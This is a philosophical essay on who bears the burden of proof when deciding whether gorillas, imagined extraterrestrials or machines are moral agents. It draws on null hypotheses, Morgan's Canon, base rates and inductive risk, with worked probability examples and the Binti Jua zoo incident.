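# The burden of proof in attributing moral agency to new kinds of beings

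## Moral agency, burdens of proof and null hypotheses

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can in principle hold morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are an uncontroversial example. Philosophers disagree about whether some animals, companies and artificial systems also qualify, and part of the disagreement is about which side has to make its case and how strong that case must be. People usually discuss this question in terms of the burden of proof or, borrowing from statistics, the null hypothesis.

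On 16 August 1996, a three-year-old boy fell about 24 feet into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo, outside Chicago. Binti Jua, an eight-year-old western lowland gorilla with her infant on her back, picked up the unconscious boy, cradled him, and put him down near a door where staff could reach him. Newsweek readers named her "Hero of the Year", according to DNAinfo (2016), and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, gave her a medal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026).

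If the medal given to the gorilla Binti Jua was only a warm gesture, nobody has to prove that she acted morally. *Morality and Rationality*, an article in the journal Zygon, defends the possibility of approving of what an animal does without the approval being moral. But if someone literally means that she was a hero, it matters why she carried the boy, and the zoo had other explanations. The Seattle Times' *Gentle Binti Just Did What Gorillas Do* (1996) gathered several of them within two weeks. Humans had raised Binti Jua after her mother rejected her, so when she became pregnant, trainers gave her a gorilla doll to carry and rewarded her for nurturing it. As soon as the boy hit the ground, keepers signalled all seven gorillas to leave, and she carried him to the door she normally used. Kenneth Gould, who worked with primates at the Yerkes Research Center in Atlanta, thought her behaviour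 was predictable because gorillas are usually gentle with strangers.

The keepers' signal explains her route but not why she took the boy with her, though the doll training might. What she did is also less certain than the medal suggests. The Stanford entry describes her as keeping the other gorillas away from the child. A zoo worker quoted in Chicagoist's *A Brookfield Zoo Gorilla Cradled An Injured Child In 1996* (2016) called her only "somewhat protective", recalling that she turned a shoulder to the others. Keepers were using hoses to hold those gorillas back throughout.

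Nearly four years later, a psychologist writing in Discover asked whether she would have done the same for a conscious boy, a cat, a teddy bear or a bag of potato chips. We cannot tell from one incident. The case for heroism fails if she would have cradled the potato chips, and even if she would not have, her admirers still have to explain why concern for an injured child should make her a moral agent. Those who attributed her behavior entirely to training were also making a claim about her, so they may have to defend it too.

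### Agents, patients and causes

*On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Semler 2025), gives an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human. Tommy is causally responsible for the damage in all three cases, but causal responsibility requires little. Storms have it, and so do people who do harm by pure accident.

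An agent is a being that can act as opposed to merely behaving. On the standard philosophical theory, which Semler (2025) sets out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, an event is an intentional action if it has the right kind of causal connection to mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. On most views, a giraffe acts when it reaches for a leaf, but not when it sneezes. The wind does not act at all. Moral agents are a subset of agents. Semler's example of an agent outside that subset is a toddler, who can act but does not yet have moral concepts such as wrongness.

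A second zoo incident shows that people can respond to a harm without settling much about moral agency. In May 2016 a male gorilla called Harambe dragged a three-year-old boy through shallow water at Cincinnati Zoo, and staff shot the gorilla. They had to judge the danger, but not whether Harambe was guilty. Praise and blame do depend on moral agency, and they go together, so anyone who takes Binti Jua's medal literally has to be ready to ask whether Harambe deserved blame.

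A moral patient, by contrast, is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can itself do wrong. The three-year-old at Brookfield was certainly a moral patient and hardly a moral agent. In the encyclopedia entry *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) uses "recipients" for beings to whom others owe consideration for their own sakes, and notes that theories disagree about how agents and recipients relate. Kantians hold that persons are the only agents and the only recipients, while utilitarians count every sentient being as a recipient, including many that are not agents. Haksar thinks that every agent is also a patient, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Semler agrees that this is the common view but finds no immediately obvious reason for it. Evidence that an animal can suffer is evidence that people can wrong it, but does not yet bear on whether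 the animal can do wrong.

The definition of a moral agent describes a status without specifying which properties confer it. It also combines acting wrongly with being answerable for it, which some philosophers separate. Mark Rowlands, for instance, classifies beings that sometimes act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do as "moral subjects" rather than moral agents. Semler identifies eight related ideas called moral agency, including having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Haksar observes that whether collectives are moral agents depends on which sense of the term is meant.

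### Burdens of proof in law, argument and inquiry

A burden of proof is a duty to give reasons for a claim, and a rule that the claim fails if the reasons are inadequate. The phrase has at least three uses, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

The legal use of "burden of proof" is the most precise. A trial has to end in a verdict even if the evidence leaves the court unsure, so legal rules set out beforehand who loses in that case. Lawyers distinguish two burdens, which can fall on different parties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge or jury remains unconvinced. In an English criminal trial, the defence has to point to some evidence that the accused acted in self-defence; once it has, the prosecution must convince the jury that he did not.

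English law also once had a very similar default. Until 1998 it presumed that a child aged ten to thirteen was incapable of crime, but a prosecutor could rebut the presumption by proving that the child had known the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. For children under ten the presumption was conclusive, and still is, so evidence that a particular nine-year-old is unusually reflective makes no difference. Only the rebuttable presumption places a burden of proof on anyone. The conclusive one is a rule about whom to prosecute, and because it excludes evidence about the individual child, its defenders have to justify the rule itself. Someone who says that animals are not moral agents "until proven otherwise" should be able to say whether this presumption is rebuttable or conclusive.

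In ordinary argument there is no judge to assign the burden of proof. Roughly, whoever asserts something should give a reason for it when asked, as should a Newsweek reader who calls Binti Jua a hero. A sceptic who replies "how do you know?" has asserted very little, and needs at most to explain what is missing from the reader's case. But a sceptic who replies that Binti Jua was only doing what her training with a doll had taught her has made a causal claim, and must support it too. That claim has to account for cases like one mentioned in the Seattle Times report. About eight years earlier, at a zoo in England, a gorilla sat down beside a boy who had fallen in and gently stroked his back. If that gorilla had never had a training doll, the doll looks less important as an explanation of what Binti Jua did.

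The burden of proof works differently in inquiry, where there may be no opponent. It concerns what to believe before seeing the evidence and how much evidence it should take to change one's mind. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who arrives on Earth speaking English and whose inner workings scientists cannot yet explain. A panel of philosophers has to determine whether TJ is a moral agent. Nobody on the panel has asserted anything yet, so nobody bears the argumentative burden. The members still need a starting assumption, and Semler expects them to differ. Some will lean towards yes because TJ resembles a human, while others will lean towards no because TJ is so alien.

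These uses are easy to confuse, and the presumption of innocence shows why they should be kept separate. It protects people against the power of the state and would be a sound rule even if most defendants were guilty, so it is not evidence about defendants. Someone who uses a courtroom presumption to decide what inquirers should believe about gorillas therefore needs a further argument, either that the presumption tracks the truth or that inquiry should protect somebody in the way that courts do.

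The burden of proof also differs from the standard of proof, which is how strong the reasons must be to meet the burden. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require the prosecution to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The burden and the standard can vary independently. In England, for example, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, but only to the civil standard. Two people might agree that the burden lies with Binti Jua's admirers and still disagree about the video, because one requires heroism to be the most likely explanation and the other requires every rival explanation to be ruled out. The second standard is so strict that many human rescuers would not count as heroes under it, since observers have to infer their motives too.

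### What a null hypothesis is

In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is a precise claim, usually that there is no effect or no difference. Researchers calculate how probable each possible result would be if the claim were true. They reject the claim if the actual result is among those that would then occur only rarely, often less than 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose a keeper wants to know whether a gorilla responds to an infant's distress. Ten times, the keeper leaves out a sack and a doll of the same size that plays a recording of crying, and notes which one the gorilla picks up. The null hypothesis is that the gorilla has no preference, so each choice is like the toss of a fair coin. If so, the probability that she picks the doll at least nine times is 11/1024, or about 1 per cent, and the probability that she picks it at least eight times is 56/1024, or about 5.5 per cent. The keeper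 can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level only if the gorilla picks the doll at least nine times.

Now suppose that she picks the doll eight times. The keeper cannot reject the null hypothesis, but has not shown that she has no preference. Exactly eight dolls out of ten has a probability of about 4 per cent if she has no preference, and about 23 per cent if she favours the doll seven times in ten. The result therefore supports that preference over indifference by a factor of about five. Ten trials are too few. A gorilla who favoured the doll seven times in ten would reach the nine needed to reject the null hypothesis only about 15 per cent of the time. With a hundred trials, the keeper would detect the same preference about 99 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this probability of detecting a real effect the power of a test, and without knowing it one can conclude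 very little from a failure to reject.

Applying the term "null hypothesis" to moral agency raises a further problem. The keeper chose "no preference" as the null hypothesis because it yields exact probabilities, and could do so without believing it. "Binti Jua is not a moral agent" yields no such probabilities, so we cannot calculate from it how likely a gorilla who is not a moral agent would be to cradle a fallen child. People who call it the null hypothesis generally mean, more loosely, that it is the default assumption until someone meets the burden of proof. That assumption may be a good one, but statistics does not supply the reasons for it.

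The comparison with null hypotheses does help to identify the possible mistakes. A researcher can reject a null hypothesis that is true or fail to reject one that is false. Similarly, someone can treat a being as a moral agent when it is not one (false attribution) or treat a moral agent as if it were not one (false denial). A lower standard of proof makes false attribution more likely and a higher standard makes false denial more likely, so the choice of standard depends partly on how bad each mistake would be.

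### Denying, suspending judgement and acting as if

If the evidence about Binti Jua falls short of whatever the right standard is, one could deny that she is a moral agent, but that is a belief about her and needs support like any other. One could instead suspend judgement, believing neither that she is a moral agent nor that she isn't. One could also act as if she were not a moral agent, giving her neither medals nor blame, while leaving open whether she is one. An acquittal is similar, because the court must treat the defendant as not guilty even if a juror thinks he probably did it.

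These responses are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same behaviour. The zoo would treat Binti Jua no differently whether its staff denied her moral agency or had no opinion. But someone who has denied it may feel the need to explain away new evidence, such as another gorilla picking up a child, whereas someone who has suspended judgement has no earlier conclusion to defend.

Suspending judgement is also compatible with the opposite policy. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) discusses the philosopher Johansson's proposal that if a machine shows the observable features people ordinarily take as signs of the mental capacities needed for moral agency, people should treat it as if it had those capacities. On the reading that Behdadi and Munthe find most charitable, the proposal is about practice and takes no position on what consciousness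 ultimately is.

Suspending judgement is not enough in practice. Semler's panel has to advise on TJ's place in society before TJ goes free. Any recommendation will either treat TJ as a moral agent in some respects or not, so the panel risks false attribution or false denial even if every member remains undecided. Decisions about how to treat a gorilla with a medal carry the same risks. We therefore need to know where the burden of proof lies when someone claims that a new kind of being is a moral agent, and what would meet that burden.

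## Whether the evidence justifies starting from denial

Behdadi writes in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* that most researchers doubt that any nonhuman animal is a moral agent. Suppose a dog has chewed up the newspaper and looks guilty when its owner scolds it. A common objection is that the dog could have learned by association, without any grasp of wrongdoing, that cowering cuts a scolding short. Because that explanation is simpler, on this view, we should not say that the dog feels guilty.

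The general case for denial as the default assumption has four premises:

1. Whoever asserts that a being has a property must show that it does.
2. If a simpler explanation fits what the being does, we should prefer it.
3. Moral agents are rare among known things, so a new candidate is probably not one.
4. People see minds where there are none, so the impression that something is a moral agent counts for little.

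If the case for starting from denial works, we should believe that a gorilla, a company or TJ, Semler's imagined extraterrestrial, is not a moral agent until someone produces strong evidence that it is. That goes further than suspending judgement. Even if true, the premises about assertion and over-attribution only give us reasons not to believe that a dog is a moral agent, and someone with no opinion on the matter already doesn't believe it. The case for denial rather than agnosticism has to rest on the premises about simplicity and rarity.

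### "It lacks the capacity" is also a claim

A sceptic who denies that Binti Jua acted morally needs to give a reason, just as her admirers do. Sceptics about animal minds often deny much more than that. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss quote a 2008 paper, co-written by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, on the human ability to reinterpret the world in symbolic terms. The 2008 paper concludes that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it", which is an assertion about every other species on Earth.

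Whether a claim is positive depends largely on how it is worded, so the rule that only positive claims need proof gives little support for starting from denial. A sceptic who says "the dog is not sorry" usually also means "the dog cowers only because cowering has worked before", which sounds like a positive claim. Nor is a good method for finding a property necessarily a good method for ruling it out. *Can a marker approach exclude?*, an article on animal consciousness, separates the question of which animals we can know are conscious from the question of which we can know are not. We may be able to recognise consciousness when it is present without being able to establish that it is absent.

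Psychology students learn early that a false positive is worse than a false negative, which is part of why the sceptical default seems respectable. Andrews and Huss think that people misapply this lesson. Suppose a researcher tests gorillas for empathy and finds nothing significant, but gorillas do have empathy. If she draws no conclusion, she has missed a truth, which statisticians call a Type II error. If she announces that gorillas lack empathy, she has said something false. Andrews and Huss call this a "Type-IIA error" and regard it as much more serious.

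It is reasonable to think that missing a truth is better than asserting a falsehood, but a sceptic who relies on this principle cannot go on to say that gorillas lack empathy. If she does, she risks asserting a falsehood, just as a colleague who says they have it does, and she loses the usual reason for preferring her kind of mistake. Andrews and Huss (2014) therefore conclude, in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, that psychologists' preference for false negatives cannot justify being more afraid of anthropomorphism than of "anthropectomy". They coined this word, from the Greek for "human" and "cut out", for the error of wrongly denying animals a human trait.

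They also hold that there is no direct epistemic reason to make either hypothesis the null. One textbook recommends making the dull or disappointing outcome the null, but people disagree about which outcome that is. Some would find it amazing if apes could read minds, while others would find it just as amazing if our closest relatives shared none of our psychology.

I think this last step is too quick.

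Although neither the wording of a claim nor the ranking of errors favours the sceptic, one hypothesis can be more probable than another before anyone tests them. If moral agents are rare, that is a reason to start closer to denial. Andrews and Huss show that sceptics have to argue for their starting point, but this doesn't settle whether they can do so successfully.

### Simpler explanations and Morgan's Canon

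The premise about simplicity usually rests on a principle from Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist who thought his contemporaries were too quick to credit animals with reason. They did so when a dog learned to open a latched gate with its nose, though it might have learned by trial and error. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan wrote that "in no case" may we interpret an action as the exercise of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the exercise of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". Fitzpatrick quotes the passage in *Against Morgan's Canon* and argues that the science of animal minds does not need the principle.

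Morgan's Canon is ambiguous about what to do when a higher and a lower explanation fit the evidence equally well. Under what Fitzpatrick calls the Conservative Canon, researchers should accept the lower explanation, while the Restraining Canon only requires them not to accept the higher one. Morgan wavered between the two. Some behaviourists later read him as banning talk of animal minds, which assumes from the outset that minds are uniquely human. Others might treat the Canon as only a warning to students about past mistakes. The Conservative Canon is the relevant version for anyone who wants to start from denial but let evidence count.

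Suppose the evidence fits equally well with a dog feeling guilty and with it having learned to cower. Under the Conservative Canon, we conclude that it learned to cower, though the evidence doesn't favour that explanation. Fitzpatrick objects that staying neutral is enough to prevent hasty attribution, while a standing preference for lower explanations makes under-attribution more likely. He uses the term "armchair denialism" for the habit of thinking up a lower explanation and accepting it because it could be true. His example is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who concluded, at least provisionally, that animals lack metacognition (the ability to think about one's own thinking) because simpler processes could explain the experiments.

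Simplicity does not clearly justify the preference, because explanations can be simple in several ways. Morgan thought that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often the one we would give for the same behaviour in a human, so he saw his Canon as going against simplicity. Fitzpatrick reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal argue from evolution that if humans and a closely related ape behave alike, it can be simpler to suppose that one mechanism evolved in their common ancestor than that two evolved separately.

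Explaining behavior by learned habits can also require assuming a complicated past. We might need one history of training to explain what Binti Jua did and another to explain why a gorilla at a different zoo stroked a fallen boy's back. A general tendency to comfort the young would explain both, though it would not by itself make either gorilla a moral agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes Sober's wider view that parsimony makes a hypothesis more plausible only against the background assumptions of a particular inquiry. If we know that a dog has been scolded hundreds of times, that knowledge makes the learning explanation more plausible, but the explanation's being "lower" does not. A universal preference for lower explanations would need a justification that held whatever we knew about the animal, and simplicity does not provide one.

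The Restraining Canon is more modest. One defender, Karin D'Arcy, says that it puts pressure on psychologists to design better experiments. Fitzpatrick asks why only higher explanations should face this pressure, since psychologists have also accepted lower ones on poor evidence. For much of the twentieth century, many assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is. Throughout that time, he could have settled for the lower explanation that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would not have found the dance language if he had.

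Fitzpatrick's replacement, Evidentialism, is that we should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives us reason to prefer it to its rivals. Sober writes that the only "prophylactic" we need against the errors that worried Morgan is "empiricism". This seems right as a rule about belief. Researchers can still demand that anyone who attributes guilt to a dog rule out learned cowering, but those who see only learned cowering must also find out whether the dog cowers in situations where cowering has never helped it.

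### How rare moral agents are

Morgan had a better argument for his Canon than simplicity. According to the Stanford entry, he thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and will therefore be rarer in nature. The philosopher Adrian Currie reads the Canon similarly, arguing that ancient and easily evolved traits are more widespread, so explanations that appeal to them start with an advantage. The rarity of a trait affects how likely a given being is to have it. If only one in a thousand beings of some kind were moral agents, we should start out nearly certain that the next one was not.

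How rare moral agents are depends on the comparison group. They are certainly rare among known things if rivers and bacteria count, but a doctor estimating how likely a patient is to have a disease looks at people like the patient. Fitzpatrick makes this point against Carruthers, who appealed to the rarity of metacognition. Fruit flies probably have brains too small for metacognition, but primates closely related to humans are more likely than most animals to share a rare human capacity. The comparison group is harder to choose for TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks fluent English, because moral agents are common among fluent English speakers but unknown among extraterrestrials.

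Starting from denial also risks circularity. Irina Mikhalevich, a philosopher of science, has criticised a similar argument about animals, which favours associative learning as an explanation of their behaviour because it is found throughout the animal kingdom. As the Stanford entry summarises her objection, if researchers credit associative learning whenever the evidence is ambiguous, it will look widespread partly because of that practice. The same could happen with moral agency. The uncontroversial moral agents are all human, but if people demand extraordinary proof before recognising any others, that is partly a result of their demand.

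The circularity is only partial, because we have good reasons to leave out rivers and thermostats, and those reasons do not depend on any policy about burdens of proof. Rarity therefore justifies a low starting credence (degree of belief) for a great many things. But the right credence will differ between a sponge, a dog and a gorilla, so rarity cannot justify one rule for all of them. A low credence also differs from a default assumption because any relevant evidence can shift it, whereas a default stays in place until the evidence reaches some threshold.

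### Whether people see minds everywhere

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes. Almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, as fighting or chasing one another. The Stanford entry cites this and later studies as evidence that people over-attribute mental states, prompted by cues such as eyes. The film is better evidence of how people describe things than of what they believe, since someone can say that a triangle is chasing a circle without thinking that triangles have goals. Still, a tendency this strong probably misleads some people when they watch a gorilla.

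*Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that people also make the opposite mistake and are too sceptical about animal sentience. How readily people attribute sentience depends on the animal. Perry, in *Why Our Attitudes to Animal Minds Matter for Justice*, cites research by the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, in which 94 per cent of people believed that dogs are sentient, about two-thirds believed it of rats, and fewer than half believed it of carp. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that people overrate human performance and then fault animals for falling short of it, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". If people attribute sentience too readily to dogs and not readily enough to carp, starting from denial in every case will correct the first error but worsen the second.

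Even where over-attribution is the only bias, it does not support denial. A thermometer that always reads too high gives poor evidence that a room is warm, but its error is no evidence that the room is cold. One can correct the reading or get a better thermometer. Researchers studying animal minds can likewise rely less on impressions and more on controlled experiments. According to the Stanford entry, Mike Dacey, another philosopher, proposes that they counter the bias directly by imagining intelligent behaviour in animals they would not normally humanise, such as insects.

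### What a weak test can show

Sceptics often point out that nobody has found good evidence of moral agency in a particular animal. How much that matters depends on how likely researchers were to find such evidence if the animal were a moral agent. Byrne (2021), in *In Defense of Fishing*, credits the psychologist Lewis Petrinovich with showing how easily researchers can appear to support a null hypothesis by running experiments with too little statistical power.

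Suppose we start with a credence of 0.20 that a being is a moral agent, and we have a test that is positive for 30 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of non-agents. Imagine 1,000 beings like this one, of which 200 are agents. On average, the test will be positive for 60 of the 200 agents and 40 of the 800 others. Of the 100 beings with positive results, 60 are agents, so a positive result raises our credence to 0.60. Of the 900 with negative results, 140 are agents, so a negative result lowers our credence only to 140/900, or about 0.16.

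The test misses most agents, so a negative result is likely whether or not the being is one. If the test detected 95 per cent of agents with the same rate of false alarms, a negative result would lower our credence to about 0.01. A test can also be weak because non-agents often pass it. If a dog that understood wrongdoing would look guilty 90 per cent of the time, and a dog that had merely learned to cower would do so 80 per cent of the time, the look would be only slight evidence that a dog understood wrongdoing. These figures are invented for illustration.

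| Test | Positive if an agent | Positive if not | Credence after a negative | Credence after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most agents | 30% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Detects most agents | 95% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Guilty look | 90% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last row shows that the sceptic is partly right about the dog. If learned cowering predicts the look almost as well as guilt does, seeing the look should hardly change our minds. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, describes a stronger sceptical complaint about experiments on mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states to others. On this "alternative-hypothesis objection", results are not good evidence for mindreading if a hypothesis without mindreading can account for them. But almost any result has some alternative explanation, so what matters is how probable that explanation makes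 the result. In the first row, a being that is not an agent can also produce a positive result, yet such a result triples our credence.

A credence of 0.16 may be low enough to deny that the being is a moral agent, but then 0.20 was nearly low enough before the test, and the denial rests almost entirely on the starting credence. A sceptic who cites the negative result as the reason for denial is mistaken about the reason and still has to defend the 0.20. For a being that nobody has tested, denial can rest only on the starting credence.

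Five negative results in a row on the first test would lower the credence to about 0.05, and one positive after that would raise it to about 0.25. This assumes that the results are independent given what the being is. If all five tests ask a gorilla to do something that only makes sense to humans, the gorilla may fail them all for the same reason, and the fifth failure adds little evidence beyond the first.

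### Other defaults, or none

Several philosophers accept that the sceptical default is a mistake but disagree about what should replace it. Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that earlier critics paid too much attention to researchers' preference for false negatives and too little to their choice of null hypothesis. She proposes using the best-supported hypothesis as the null instead of the most parsimonious one. This would keep the usual statistical safeguards while removing what she calls the "underattribution bias". If most evidence suggested that gorillas comfort the distressed, researchers would start from that assumption and sceptics would have to overturn it.

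Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, calls Mikhalevich's rule a step in the right direction but thinks it still distorts the evidence. The rule makes the best-supported hypothesis the null, whether it leads "by an inch or a mile". Suppose we are 51 per cent confident that gorillas comfort the distressed and 99 per cent confident that they recognise their own infants. The rule protects both claims equally, though a modest experiment should be able to overturn the first but not the second.

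Dacey would have no defaults at all. Researchers can keep statistical null hypotheses, such as "the gorilla picks the doll half the time", because these concern the distribution of something they measure. But "the gorilla feels no concern" is compatible with many distributions, so testing one of them can neither refute nor establish it. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, likewise call it unjustified to label the simpler hypothesis a null and accept it until something refutes it. For deciding what to believe, Dacey's position seems the best of these. It still requires a starting credence, but it lets the evidence count from the beginning and in proportion to its strength.

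Kristin Andrews would reverse the default, at least for consciousness. She proposed this in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), a conference paper, and developed it in the journal *Mind & Language* in 2024. Researchers usually look for markers of consciousness, features that go with conscious processing in humans, and then ask which other animals have them. Andrews argues that this method cannot settle which animals are conscious. If we apply it to the nematode worm *C. elegans*, we must accept that the worm is conscious, give up the particular markers, or stop using markers to answer the question. She chooses the last option. She thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness first, and that we will get one sooner if we assume that all animals are conscious and ask how they are conscious instead of whether they are.

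This argument is about how to make progress, and an assumption can help research without being true. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (Sebo, 2026) draws this distinction by separating four purposes that a default about consciousness might serve. In scientific theory we want the assumption that best reflects current evidence, and in scientific practice the one that will produce the most progress. In ethical theory we want the assumption that best balances the risks of error, and in ethical practice the one that people can be brought to act on. Sebo expects scientific theory to favour more exclusionary assumptions than scientific practice, and ethical theory to favour more inclusive assumptions than ethical practice. A biologist can therefore plan experiments on the assumption that worms are conscious while thinking it fairly unlikely that they are.

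For scientific theory, Sebo recommends avoiding extreme starting points. For beings that seem relevantly similar to confirmed cases, he suggests a probability such as 25, 50 or 75 per cent, or a range as wide as 10 to 90 per cent. He also mentions forthcoming work by Derek Shiller and colleagues, who check candidate starting points against familiar cases. They find that probabilities above 10 per cent, once combined with the evidence, seem to give the most plausible results for humans and chickens. This is a sensible way to choose a starting probability, provided we already agree about the familiar cases.

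Keeping the four purposes apart is harder in practice, as Sebo admits. People who hear that "all living beings are conscious" is a working hypothesis may come away thinking it more likely. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau had a related worry about a 2024 declaration, initially signed by more than 280 researchers, that there is at least a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, Lau (2024) called the declaration a broad overstatement that could hurt research. So a reversed default might slow the science it is supposed to help. The sceptical default carries the same danger. It began in many laboratories as a working rule, and some researchers now report it as a finding.

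### From consciousness to moral agency

Most of this debate concerns consciousness and cognition. Only some of it applies to moral agency, but that includes all the points about reasoning. "This gorilla is not a moral agent" is a claim, whatever moral agency turns out to be. A weak test for moral agency is as uninformative as a weak test for anything else. And if people are biased towards attributing moral agency, that is not evidence that a being lacks it.

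Andrews's reversal does not carry over to moral agency. One can at least argue that all animals are conscious, and some theories attribute consciousness to very simple systems. Hardly anyone would say that all animals are moral agents, and asking how a sponge is a moral agent is unlikely to teach researchers anything. A narrower working hypothesis might still be useful. For example, researchers who assumed that dogs hold each other to rules during play could design studies to find out which rules.

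The starting credences for consciousness and moral agency should differ too. A toddler is conscious but not yet a moral agent, so even if we were certain that a being was conscious, we could still doubt that it was a moral agent. If moral agency requires consciousness, as many philosophers hold, our credence that TJ is a moral agent cannot be higher than our credence that TJ is conscious, and should normally be lower. This is a respectable reason to start closer to denial for moral agency than for consciousness, though it doesn't apply for philosophers who think a moral agent need not be conscious.

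Perry wants us to presume that animals act intentionally, as well as that they are sentient, until someone proves otherwise. He knows of no earlier argument for presuming intentional action. But a being can act intentionally without being a moral agent, as Semler's toddler does, so accepting Perry's presumption would not settle whether we should start by denying moral agency.

Morgan's Canon gives less support for denying moral agency than for denying higher cognition. A lower explanation of a cognitive feat appears to compete with a higher one, though the Stanford entry notes that both kinds of process may contribute to the same behaviour. A lower explanation competes less clearly with moral agency. A woman who returns a lost wallet out of habit, because her parents praised her for honesty as a child, has still done the right thing, and we still hold her responsible if she keeps the next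 one. Showing that Binti Jua learned to carry infants by practising with a doll therefore counts against her moral agency only if acts with that sort of history cannot be moral, and the Canon gives no reason to think so.

Sebo's ethical argument for attributing consciousness under uncertainty is the hardest to apply to moral agency, because it depends on the harm of ignoring a being that can suffer. We can recognise that the gorilla Binti Jua suffers, and protect her, without deciding whether she can do right or wrong. Anyone who argues that caution should set the default for moral agency has to say what she would lose if we wrongly denied that she is a moral agent.

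## Setting the burden by the cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that this risk brings ethics into science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

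One objection is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This is not very convincing, since a person can be 70 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a further claim about the number. But even if scientists only report probabilities, someone still has to decide whether to sell the drug, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be.

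Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the consequences of error matter well before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have since examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 a panel of seven could not agree and took a majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless regulation, while counting none may leave the public exposed. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Researchers who score videos of gorillas also face borderline cases, such as an arm around an infant that might be comfort or restraint.

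Douglas thinks values should help decide which errors to risk when the evidence is uncertain, but she does not treat a bad consequence as evidence against a hypothesis. Some critics reject even this indirect role for values. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that scientists have good reasons internal to science for the evidence thresholds they use. They think that letting social values set these thresholds would encourage wishful thinking and end debates too early. They also distinguish when evidence is sufficient in science from when it is sufficient for a practical decision.

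The harm of wrongly blaming a gorilla does not make her any less likely to be a moral agent, so it should not affect our credence that she is one. It does affect how high that credence should be before we blame her. The harm of a mistake can therefore set a burden of proof for treating a being as a moral agent, even if it cannot set one for believing that it is one.

### Octopuses in pain and cows with puzzles

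In 2005, an advisory panel of animal welfare scientists recommended that the European Union extend its rules on laboratory animals to cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. The 2010 directive covered cephalopods but not decapods. Birch (2017), in *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, asks how much evidence such advisers should demand before affirming that an animal has a certain mental state.

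Birch thinks that attributing pain to an animal should not require much evidence. If regulators wrongly assume that octopuses don't feel pain, researchers may legally remove their limbs without anaesthetic, whereas wrongly assuming that they do leaves no animal seriously worse off. He therefore thinks that advisers should affirm pain whenever there is credible evidence of it, even if scientists still dispute that evidence. Such evidence might be that an animal learns to give itself painkillers or to avoid places where it was hurt. Since researchers have tested so few species, he would also let good evidence from one decapod species count for all 15,000 or so.

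Birch rejects extending this into a general rule that advisers should attribute any mental state when in doubt, which would be Morgan's Canon in reverse. His reason comes from a study in which Kristin Hagen and Donald Broom (2004) taught cows to push a button that opened a gate to food. The cows' heart rates rose when they first solved the puzzle or got faster at it, but not when they had already mastered it or had yet to solve it. Perhaps cows enjoy learning, in which case farmers could relieve their boredom with puzzles. But a raised heart rate can also mean frustration, and the sample was small. If the advisers wrongly conclude that cows enjoy learning, farmers will put cows under stress for nothing, and may neglect simpler improvements that would have worked. So here the advisers should ask for more than credible evidence.

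Birch's general proposal is to set the burden of proof to maximise the expected total welfare of the non-human animals that a policy affects. He leaves out human welfare because other people already speak for it. The British bioscience industry, for instance, lobbied to exclude decapods from the directive, and if the scientists had also allowed for the industry's interests, those interests would have counted twice.

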